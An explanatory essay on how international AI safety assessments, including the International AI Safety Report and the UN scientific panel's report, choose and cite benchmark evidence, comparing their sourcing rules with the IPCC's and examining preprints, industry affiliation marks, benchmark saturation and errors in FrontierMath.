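# How AI Safety Assessments Choose Which Benchmark Evidence Counts

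## What are AI assessment reports, and why must they choose among benchmarks?

An assessment report is a document in which appointed experts summarise the state of knowledge for policymakers without doing new research. Governments have long used such reports in environmental policy, above all on climate change and biodiversity, and since 2024 they have also had them on artificial intelligence (AI). The AI reports cover what current systems can do and how dangerous they may be. Much of their evidence consists of scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. There are far more benchmarks than any report could cite, so the authors have to choose among them, and their choice can change the reader's impression of the technology.

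In its guide for authors, IPBES (the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, founded in 2012) describes an assessment as a review and synthesis of available knowledge, together with analysis and expert judgement. Authors may re-analyse existing data to answer a particular question, but they do no new primary research. Their findings should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

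Expert judgement distinguishes an assessment from a systematic review, the form best known from medicine. A systematic review addresses a narrow question fixed in advance, such as whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure in people over sixty. The reviewers publish their search terms and their rules for admitting studies, then include every study that meets those rules. Two teams using the same protocol should end up with nearly the same studies. An assessment covers dozens of questions at once, usually without such a protocol, so its writers rely much more on their own judgement to select studies.

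A system card, by contrast, is a company's document about its own model, usually published the day the model is released. The company's staff choose most of the tests, run them and write up the results, sometimes adding findings from outside testers they invited. Assessment authors can use system cards as source material, but the company that wrote them has an interest in the results.

### The climate panel as a model

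Most proposals for AI assessments start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created in 1988. By its own count, the IPCC now has 195 member governments. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how societies adapt, and ways of limiting it. Volunteer authors assess thousands of papers a year. The panel does no research, which means it also runs no models and makes no measurements, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). It works in long cycles. The current one began in July 2023, and its closing synthesis is due by late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Seventh Assessment Report* page. In December 2026, governments agreed on money for the coming year but again put off deciding when the main reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees'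 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Within about six weeks in the autumn of 2023, several politicians and technology executives asked for an AI counterpart to the IPCC. ANSA (2023) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, wanted a global panel of scientists, technology firms and independent experts modelled on the IPCC. In October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Suleyman (2023) wrote in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* that the panel, like the IPCC, should do no primary research, because a body that stays out of both research and policy proposals avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) then published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel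 on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The day before, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had announced in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that he would ask the countries attending his coming summit to nominate experts for a "State of AI Science" report, which he said was inspired by the IPCC. The National (2023) reported that he also complained that only the organisations building AI were testing it for safety, and said that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework".

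Sunak's complaint points to a difficulty in applying the climate assessment approach to AI. Climate authors don't need to take measurements themselves because universities and public agencies do most of that work. In AI, the companies being assessed do much of it. Suleyman and Schmidt recognized this and hoped that a trusted panel would persuade companies to disclose information. Where full access proved impossible, the panel would gather whatever was public. Their hope is reasonable, but a panel that runs no tests of its own would still depend on tests by people with a stake in the results.

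### Four reports in just over two years

Following Sunak's proposal, the British government led twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) in launching the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, became its chair. Sixteen writers worked under him to draft an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which was ready in May 2024. Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations (UN) nominated an advisory panel, which helped to set the scope and later commented on the full draft. The writers, senior advisers and panel members totalled 75 experts. The acknowledgements list five British organisations that gave feedback, and they mention no AI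 company.

Companies began taking part with the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which was published in January 2025 and had 96 contributing experts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined the nominating bodies, and the reviewers now included civil society groups and fourteen firms, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers kept full discretion over the content.

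The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 3 February 2026), describes the review in more detail. Subject specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, to senior advisers and to reviewers from industry, now including OpenAI, and from civil society. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so the reviewers could advise but not veto. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Over 30 countries and organisations nominated panel members. The United States, which had a Commerce Department official on the panel for both earlier versions, is not among the countries the 2026 edition names.

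The UN meanwhile set up its own panel, which an advisory body to the Secretary-General had recommended after nearly a year of study (Minkara, 2026). Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must synthesise existing research, excluding work on military AI, in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year.

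The panel's members first met in March 2026 and released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. They wrote it in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Their account of the process describes no outside review, and they plan to consult external experts more widely later. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

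The two series have separate mandates but share people and sources, so a finding that appears in both has not necessarily been confirmed twice. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least four other members of the UN panel had worked on one or more of the earlier reports as writers, advisers or national nominees. The UN panel also cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, for example when it states that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

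### From one question to a published score

The scores in these reports come from questions like this made-up example. Someone heats a sealed steel flask of ideal gas from 300 to 600 kelvin. Does the pressure (A) halve, (B) stay the same, (C) double or (D) quadruple? The makers of the benchmark keep the correct answer, C, in a separate key.

A tester's program combines the question with a fixed instruction, for example to reason first and finish with a single letter, and sends the whole text (the prompt) to the model. The model returns its working, with a letter at the end. A second program looks for that letter and compares it with the answer key. A match earns one point and anything else earns nothing, so a correct explanation with a garbled last line can score zero. The final score is the total points divided by the number of questions, so 190 matches on a test of 200 questions make 95%.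 This single figure then appears in the company's announcement, on public leaderboards and eventually in the assessment report. Other benchmarks ask for a number, or for a piece of software that has to pass certain checks, but the procedure is much the same.

A good deal drops out along the way. Someone decided how to word the instruction, how long the model might reason and whether it could search the web. Someone also decided whether to publish a single attempt or the average of several. Even the plain percentage needs some care. With four options, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at the rest will score, on average,

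*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

The United Nations panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. Under the formula, a score of 36% corresponds to knowing about 15% of the answers, and 95% to knowing about 93%. The formula simplifies by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but the correction suggests that the published scores understate the improvement.

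### Why the authors have to choose

Few of these scores have been through peer review, in which independent researchers advise a journal or conference whether to accept a manuscript, reject it or ask for changes. Peer review commonly takes months, so many benchmark papers reach readers as preprints, which their authors post publicly before peer review or without it, usually on the online repository arXiv. Other results appear only in grey literature, which is material published outside journals and conferences, such as company reports, system cards and government papers.

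The UN report relies on both. The scores that open its chapter on evidence come from the websites of Scale AI, a data company that helped to make one of the tests, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The panel cites preprints for its warnings that models may have memorised test answers during training and that many tests have become too easy. This isn't necessarily a fault, since IPBES also admits grey literature and each assessment body has its own rules about it. An AI assessment that accepted only peer-reviewed scores would have few recent ones to report.

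Scores also go out of date quickly. The best result on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the UN panel. Newer results overtook the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report before it was published. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI shared early results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he had thought out of reach until recently.

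Those o3 figures came from the company that built the model, as such figures usually do. According to the United Nations panel, the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The panel also writes that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

The choice of benchmark can change an assessment's conclusions even when all the scores are honest. The UN panel reported that in spring 2026 the best models answered around 95% of GPQA Diamond correctly, while the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for them, was 45%. An official who saw only the GPQA Diamond score would conclude that AI could answer nearly all expert-level science questions, but would think it still failed more than half the time if shown only Humanity's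 Last Exam. Performance also varies across abilities. Bengio and colleagues found leading systems that excelled at difficult mathematics but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

Policymakers have to act on such evidence or wait for better, a choice the reports call the "evidence dilemma". As Bengio and colleagues define it, the dilemma arises because AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel uses the same term with a somewhat different emphasis. It writes in its summary that policymakers need evidence, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to decide. That sentence omits the risk of acting too early, which Bengio and colleagues put first, though a later chapter does mention decisions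 made with insufficient scientific grounding. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait", as UN News' *'The science is here': UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* reported. The panel's mandate does not allow it to give such policy advice.

The authors face a smaller version of the same dilemma whenever they pick a score. If they wait for one that independent researchers have reproduced and reviewers have checked, it may describe a model that few people still use. The score in the newest system card is current, but it may not yet have been confirmed by anyone outside the developer.

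## Which sources may a report cite, and how far can it rely on preprints?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) faced this question long before anyone assessed AI, and it tightened its rules on sources after a public embarrassment. Peer review is a large part of its claim to authority. Most of the literature it uses has already passed review at a journal, according to *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's book on the panel. The panel's own drafts then go through further rounds of comment from scientists, outside organisations and governments.

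Even so, the panel has never relied only on journals. Hicks and Ward explain that its authors give priority to peer-reviewed work wherever it exists, but may also cite government and industry reports, which can add breadth and depth. National energy statistics, or a city's account of how it prepared for floods, seldom appear in a journal, and an assessment that left them out would contain less information about what countries actually do.

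The current rules are in an annex to the IPCC (2018) procedures. Authors who use grey literature have extra responsibility for its quality, and each chapter team must review a source before relying on it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social networking sites, broadcasts and personal communications are not acceptable. If a source is not publicly available, authors must send a copy to the staff who support their working group, so that reviewers can ask to see it. In recent cycles, an early draft could cite a manuscript still under review, but the final report could keep it only if a journal had accepted it before the literature cut-off.

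### How a wrong date reached the 2007 report

The rules were looser for the panel's 2007 report. In the version that the National Academies Press reprints, lead authors could use peer-reviewed literature, manuscripts that reviewers could obtain, and "selected non-peer review literature". Anyone who cited unpublished material had to supply a copy.

The IPCC's chapter on Asia stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, and perhaps sooner, if warming continued at its current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* story reporting the remarks of a single glaciologist. Science 2.0's *InterAcademy Council Report Urges Fundamental Reform of IPCC*, though hostile to the panel, rightly calls the magazine story speculation. Glaciologists who later looked for the origin of the figures also found a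 1996 study by Vladimir Kotlyakov with a similar forecast for all glaciers outside the polar regions, but for the year 2350, so someone may have misread the date.

During review of the draft, the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, but the authors kept it. The panel expressed regret in January 2010, and together with the United Nations it asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) pointed out that the council's committee did not examine the panel's scientific conclusions.

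The committee did not recommend a ban on grey literature. Its chair, the economist Harold Shapiro, said that such material "often is relevant and appropriate for inclusion", Scientific American reported. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reports that peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science volume of the panel's 2001 report, 59% in the volume on impacts and 36% in the volume on limiting climate change. A strict rule would have removed most of the sources in that last volume, but few of those in the physical science volume.

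The InterAcademy Council criticised the guidance as vague and found that authors often failed to follow it. It wanted more specific guidelines, including a list of unacceptable types of literature, and stricter enforcement. It also wanted authors to flag unpublished and unreviewed sources. They were already supposed to do this, but the committee had found few such flags in the 2007 report.

Some changes were under way by then. In a note for the panel's October 2010 session, an IPCC task group described how authors working on two special reports were briefed on handling unreviewed sources. Governments adopted revised procedures in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011). The procedures now name unacceptable sources and include a protocol for dealing with possible errors. The flag did not last, and the reference lists in the panel's later reports mix journal articles and grey literature without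 marking which is which.

A peer-review requirement would probably have prevented the error, but so would a much easier check. Anyone who followed the WWF report's reference would have found a magazine article. The AI reports contain similar chains of citations. The UN panel took its statement about Olympiad gold medals from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which cites a news item in *Nature*. This claim is true, but a reader of the UN report has to go back through two documents to reach a journalist's account of what the companies achieved.

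### The promise to cite "only high-quality sources"

In the introduction to the May 2024 interim version of the first AI assessment, Bengio admitted that some sources had not been peer-reviewed because the field was moving so fast. He nevertheless committed the report to "citing only high-quality sources" and listed six criteria for such sources.

A convenient preprint to try them on is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, posted in March 2025. They timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. From the results they estimated the length of task, in human working time, that an agent could complete at a given success rate. The preprint came out after the interim version, but the 2026 edition leans on it heavily for the finding that this length doubles about every seven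 months. These are the criteria, with the result for each:

- The piece is an original contribution that advances the field. METR's preprint passes, since it introduced a new way of measuring progress. Almost any new benchmark is original, however, and it may take years to tell whether it advanced anything.
- It engages comprehensively with the existing literature and interprets it accurately. A specialist can check this fairly quickly, and the preprint does well. But authors can describe everybody else's work correctly and still get their own scores wrong.
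- It discusses possible objections in good faith. Kwa and colleagues consider whether their tasks resemble ordinary programming, and they repeat part of the analysis on a different benchmark. A reader can see that the objections are there. Good faith concerns the authors' motives, which are harder to see.
- It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of them critically. This is the most useful criterion for benchmarks, because a score depends on how testers prompted the model, how many attempts it had and which tools it could use. METR explains all this at length, whereas companies announcing a new model often give a few lines.
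- It highlights its methodological limitations. The tasks lack the mess of real projects, such as incomplete information or the need to coordinate with others. Bengio and colleagues pass that warning on to their readers.
- It has been influential in the scientific community. The preprint became so within months. On the day METR posted it, it would have failed, although the text was the same.

METR's preprint is a strong source by this standard. But the six criteria don't cover whether anyone outside the team has replicated the result, whether outsiders can access the data, or who funded the work. These are obvious questions to ask about a benchmark score, since a thorough, candid and widely read paper can still contain a wrong number. The list also doesn't specify how many criteria a source must meet, so a writer can cite one that meets only three.

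In the full edition of January 2025, Bengio retained the promise and all six points, but called them "indicators" of quality instead of "criteria", the interim version's word. The change may only reflect an editor's preference, but it loosens the commitment a little, because a source that lacks an indicator of quality may still be good.

By 2026, the introduction no longer included the promise. There and in "About this Report", Bengio and colleagues mention a "broad range" of evidence and warn that it is much stronger for some risks than for others, but they no longer list what makes a source good enough to cite.

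The UN panel is equally general in its opening pages, where it writes that its report reflects the "best available evidence" at the time of publication and that its members had full discretion over the content. Its reference list includes papers from *Nature* and *Science*, preprints, a Reuters story, a report by the consultancy McKinsey and a blog post by Google's chief executive, with no marks to distinguish the types of source. At least four works appear twice under different numbers, which is understandable in a report written in three months but makes the evidence look slightly more extensive than it is.

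### What the asterisk tells the reader

Unlike the climate panel, the International AI Safety Report has, since its interim version, put an asterisk after some reference numbers, both in the text and in the list at the end. The asterisks mark what Bengio and colleagues call "industry-affiliated references", meaning that a for-profit AI company published the paper or more than half of its authors work for one.

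The mark is useful because readers see it next to the claim. In the 2026 edition, two scores introduce the section on what AI can currently do. Leading models get over 90% on MMLU, a test of undergraduate-level knowledge in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Both reference numbers have an asterisk, and the reference list shows that the sources are OpenAI and Google, so an official who notices this knows that the companies were describing their own products.

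The asterisk does not show whether a source is favourable to the industry, however. Researchers at Apple wrote the preprint cited for the warning that models do much worse on maths problems once irrelevant information is added. A team mostly from the AI company Cohere wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one of the sources for the point that scores can be inflated. Both have asterisks, so a reader who discounted every starred reference would lose some of the best criticism as well as the advertising.

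Some papers without an asterisk also seem to meet the definition. The writers cite two articles in *Nature* to support the statement that AI can diagnose more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings. Most authors on both articles worked at Google, yet neither article has an asterisk, and neither does any other peer-reviewed source in that section. Perhaps the compilers considered journal publication a sufficient safeguard, or perhaps they overlooked the affiliations. Either way, a reader who relies on the definition will conclude that independent researchers produced the medical results.

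The definition covers where authors work but not who funds them, so it does not include a university laboratory that depends on a company's grants or free computing credit. It also leaves out FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to produce. OpenAI had access to most of the problems. The 2026 edition includes FrontierMath scores in a chart taken from Epoch AI's website, without an asterisk. This follows the definition, because Epoch AI is not a for-profit AI company, but most readers would want to know that OpenAI paid for a test used to score its own models.

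And the executive summary has no reference numbers, so it has no asterisks either. Many policymakers will read only those few pages.

### Counting the references in one section

The "Current capabilities" section of the 2026 edition gives a rough idea of how much of the evidence is peer reviewed. Each source cited in the section's text or figure captions counts once in the tally below, and its type comes from its entry in the report's reference list. Journal articles and papers in conference proceedings count as peer reviewed, and papers listed on arXiv or a similar server count as preprints. Documents that AI companies issued under their own names form a third group. "Other" covers institute reports, working papers, websites and one news item.

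| Type of source | Number | Share | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewed | 28 | 32% | 0 |
| Preprint | 39 | 44% | 19 |
| Company document | 13 | 15% | 13 |
| Other | 8 | 9% | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 100% | 32 (36%) |

Three entries are listed as institutional reports but link to arXiv, so they could be classified as either reports or preprints. Counting them as preprints would raise the preprint total to 42.

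The count probably understates the amount of reviewed work. Some papers had already come out at a conference or in a journal when Bengio and colleagues cited the preprint. *Generative Agents*, a well-known study of simulated human behaviour, appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, and the Apple paper on mathematics was accepted at a conference in 2025. On the other hand, a single section may not be typical of the whole. With those cautions, a share of about a third is close to the 36% in the climate panel's 2001 volume on limiting climate change, and far below the 84% in its volume on physical science. (The climate figures cover journal articles only, so the true gap with physical science is wider still.)

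Which claims the peer-reviewed papers support matters more than their overall share. None of the scores that open the section comes from a peer-reviewed paper. The MMLU and GPQA scores come from company documents, the Olympiad result from a news item, and the chart of scores over time from Epoch AI's website. The peer-reviewed sources mostly cover other topics, such as productivity at work, false statements by chatbots, and differences between languages and cultures. One of them, a 2024 benchmark paper, found that models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. That result passed review, but the models tested were at least a year old when the report came out, and its readers can't tell how much of the gap remained.

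### What peer review would add

Peer review can make a paper more informative. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted a preprint about its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in September. In response to the reviewers, the company had added details about the training data and the model's safety, and had toned down language that described the model in human terms. The 2026 edition covers evidence up to December 2025 but still cites the January version.

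Reviewers rarely rerun a benchmark, though, and they often couldn't reproduce the original conditions for a company's model. They also can't check whether a developer's private training data contains the test questions, so peer review can miss a score's main weakness. Bengio and colleagues note that most developers do not track or disclose this overlap.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence tested how consistently reviewers judge machine learning papers. They were programme chairs of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading venues, and sent 166 submissions to two committees working separately. Both committees accepted 22 of the papers and both rejected 101. The committees disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

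Some disagreement would arise even between excellent committees, so it helps to compare this with pure chance. Each committee accepted about 26% of the papers. If both had drawn lots at that rate, the probability of a split decision on any one paper would have been

2 × 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.38.

The real committees disagreed on 26% of the papers, compared with the 38% expected if papers had been accepted at random. When the organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%, and a different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Decisions had not become noticeably less consistent, although the conference had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment.

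Cortes and Lawrence later compared the reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count. They found no relation among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to be cited more. Reviewers seem to recognise weak papers more reliably than they rank good ones. Acceptance at such a conference is therefore modest evidence for a paper, and rejection is even weaker evidence against it. Committees also reward novelty, which matters less to a policymaker than whether a number is right.

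Review may not even catch fabricated results, as a case from 2025 suggests. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) circulated *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint about more than a thousand scientists in the research laboratory of a large American company. It reported that they discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents with an AI tool. Newspapers covered the paper, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it. After an outside computer scientist raised questions, the two economists took their concerns to the university. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked arXiv to remove the paper.

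The preprint would have looked excellent by the interim version's six criteria. It was original and influential, discussed earlier work, and described its methods in detail. It came out shortly before the evidence cutoff for the 2025 edition, so that edition could have cited it, and the edition's own indicators would have given little reason to exclude it. The preprint is not among the 88 sources in the 2026 section on current capabilities, where a finding about AI and scientific discovery would naturally belong.

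A journal was considering the paper when MIT intervened, so nobody can know whether the reviewers would have stopped it. Reviewers normally trust that the data exist. Expert readers trusted this too, and they were the kind of experts assessments depend on. Acemoglu was a senior adviser to both full editions of the International AI Safety Report, and Autor informally reviewed the second. The problem came to light when somebody asked how the study could have been carried out.

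### Keeping preprints in

If a ban on preprints and company documents left the report with only its 28 peer-reviewed sources, the section on current capabilities would lose all of its opening scores. It would also lose some of its most valuable warnings. METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%, although they believed they were working faster, comes from an institute report. The observation that an agent's working code may still need significant human effort to fix its documentation, formatting and quality comes from the METR blog, which the climate panel's rules would exclude altogether. A ban on unreviewed sources would therefore leave the report with older evidence without reliably making it more cautious.

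Even if a report could cite only peer-reviewed work, its authors would still have to choose which studies to include. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) cites an estimate that the climate panel's first report referred to about 60% of the indexed studies on climate change, and its sixth to about 15%. The drop may partly reflect a preference for better papers, but it also increases the risk of missing something important. Al Khourdajie suggests that machine learning could help authors search and sort the literature, while experts remain responsible for judging it. He did not think the tools available in 2025 could appraise a study's quality or weigh conflicting findings.

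An assessment that continues to cite preprints can treat them more carefully than journal articles. With little effort, it could record which version it cites. Authors can revise an arXiv paper after posting it, and the server keeps each version under its own number. Most of the preprint entries in the 2026 edition omit that number, so their links open the latest version, where the score may differ from the one the writers saw. Leaderboards and company web pages are worse, since they may change without preserving the earlier version. The climate panel had a rule for this when online sources were new. The version in the National Academies Press volume required authors to archive a paper copy of any material that existed only in electronic form and state where to find it. A dated digital copy would serve the same purpose today. Shortly before publication, the writers could also check whether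 a reviewed version had appeared, which would have led them to the *Nature* paper on R1.

The reference list in an AI assessment could also include a second symbol for unreviewed work, which the InterAcademy Council wanted flagged in climate reports, and a short note on funding for cases like FrontierMath. Neither would take much space. The asterisk would have to apply to journal articles as well, as its definition already implies.

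Commissioned review would cost more, but it would address the problem more directly. The writers could pick the dozen or so unreviewed results that their main conclusions depend on and pay two or three specialists to check each one within a few weeks. Unlike conference reviewers, the specialists would not have to consider whether the paper was novel. They could ask the authors for the exact prompts, the model's answers and the scoring program, and recalculate the published figure. If a company refused to share these, the writers could report the refusal alongside the score. For a preprint like the one from MIT, the specialists could ask to speak to the laboratory.

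## How do a few benchmarks come to stand for AI progress?

A chart at the front of an assessment report becomes unreadable with more than half a dozen lines, so the report's writers can show only a tiny fraction of the available benchmarks.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) counts 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in language and image processing. Its data come from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of AI results, and end in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the totals are out of date. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, about half, had results from three or more points in time. In language processing, the most popular 10% of datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% together.

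To show a trend, a benchmark needs scores from several generations of models, and it gets them only if many developers already use it. Assessment writers therefore choose mostly from the few benchmarks that AI developers and researchers have selected for their own purposes.

### How many tests still separate the best models?

A test drops off the shortlist when it becomes too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents in which large developers reported on their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept only text-based tests with public documentation, clear scoring and fairly current results. Tests taken from the developers' documents also had to appear in at least five of them. The final sample of 60 included some widely cited benchmarks and others added to fill gaps, such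 as multilingual ones.

They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are also near the highest level the test allows. To measure this, they take the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error (SE), the amount by which such a gap would typically vary by chance:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

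The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means chance alone could easily explain the gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The finding that nearly half the tests are saturated depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error, which normally shrinks as the number of questions grows. Some tests in the sample have hundreds of thousands of questions and would have dominated the results, so the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root. For example, on an invented test of 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 91%. Under the square root, the test counts as having only 20 questions, so the standard error is 8 percentage points and the saturation index is 0.78, which is classed as high. If all 400 questions were counted, the standard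 error would be 1.8 points and the index 0.007, which is classed as very low.

When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. Their study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence about how many are saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models are stuck at 20% can count as saturated.

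Among the 60 benchmarks studied, older ones and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The link with size is partly built into the formula, since a longer test has a smaller standard error. The link with age is modest: 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks did so, too few to support a conclusion.

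### The tests in three headline charts

Three of the assessment reports chart benchmark scores over time. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report does so in the chair's late note about o3, the 2026 edition in its section on current capabilities, and the UN panel's report at the start of its chapter on evidence.

| Report | Tests in the chart | Period | Scores in the accompanying text | Source of the data |
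|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, January 2025 | FrontierMath, ARC-AGI, AIME 2024 and SWE-bench, among others | June 2023 to December 2024 | None | Companies, benchmark makers and Epoch AI |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, MATH, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond | April 2023 to November 2025 | GPQA: over 80% | Epoch AI |
| United Nations, July 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath | January 2024 to spring 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam: 8% to 45%; GPQA Diamond: 36% to about 95%; FrontierMath: 19% to 88% | Epoch AI |

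The charts cover a narrow range of abilities. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and FrontierMath contains much harder ones. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. o3's breakthrough on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, surprised Bengio, but neither of the later charts includes that test.

The UN chart has no programming test, and its three benchmarks all consist of questions with short answers that a program can check. Yet the UN panel also describes AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, as a "governance step change". An official who looked only at the chart would see rapid progress on exam questions and nothing about agents.

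### One supplier for several reports

Both later charts use data from Epoch AI, which also makes FrontierMath. Epoch AI (2024) launched its public collection of benchmark results in November 2024 to track leading models on difficult tests. It runs some of the tests itself and copies other results from outside leaderboards. Anyone may reuse the data for free if they credit the source, which helps explain why report writers like it.

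Epoch AI says it started with GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH because they were "convenient to run, not yet saturated, and frequently used". It then added a mock version of AIME, because models were nearing the top score on MATH, followed by FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Among tests run by others, it prefers those that resemble economically valuable work and would cost too much for it to run.

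The chart in the 2026 edition shows four of those five in-house tests. The edition gives no reason for the choice, though its writers may have considered dozens of others and come to the same conclusion. Convenience is a sensible consideration for a small research group setting up a website, but a weaker reason to let a test represent AI progress in a report for more than 30 governments.

Using one supplier has an advantage, because scores from different testers are often not comparable. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that testers set up the same benchmark in different ways and reach the models through different services, some of them unreliable. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% on average over 16 runs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a wider gap for OpenAI's o3-mini, which solved over 32% of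 FrontierMath in OpenAI's own test and 11% in Epoch AI's. A chart that mixed company figures with independent ones could show a jump where only the tester had changed. The January 2025 chart could have had this problem, since some of its points came from developers.

But one supplier's mistake can reach every report. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it corrected 123 problems in the first three of the four difficulty levels and removed five more, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI now puts the original version's error rate at 43% for those levels, so a model could hardly have scored more than 57%. Readers of the 2025 and 2026 charts had no way of knowing that a score of 40% was about 70% of the practical maximum.

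The UN report came out less than three weeks after the correction. Its figure of 88% is above 57%, so it must come from the corrected problems or from an adjusted score, but the panel doesn't say which version each end of its range uses. If the 19% for January 2025 was an unadjusted score on the old problems, it would be about 33% (19/57) on the new scale. The rise would then be 55 percentage points instead of 69, which is still very large.

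The FrontierMath lines in the two later charts also come from the same website, so the second chart doesn't independently confirm the first. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement either. Epoch AI publishes the models' answers to most of its tests, but for FrontierMath it publishes only their answers to ten public problems, because releasing the rest would spoil the test.

Two members of the writing group for the January 2025 edition worked at Epoch AI, and one of them was also in the group for the 2026 edition. Both editions disclose these affiliations, and people who run benchmarks are obvious candidates to write about them. Still, Epoch AI wrote the FrontierMath problems, ran the models on them and had a staff member in the group that decided what to show.

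### Why the lines are so steep

Saturated tests disappear from the charts first. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give the MMLU score in the text but leave the test out of the chart beside it. A line that stayed flat near the top would show readers little about recent progress. Benchmark makers know this and write new tests that current models fail.

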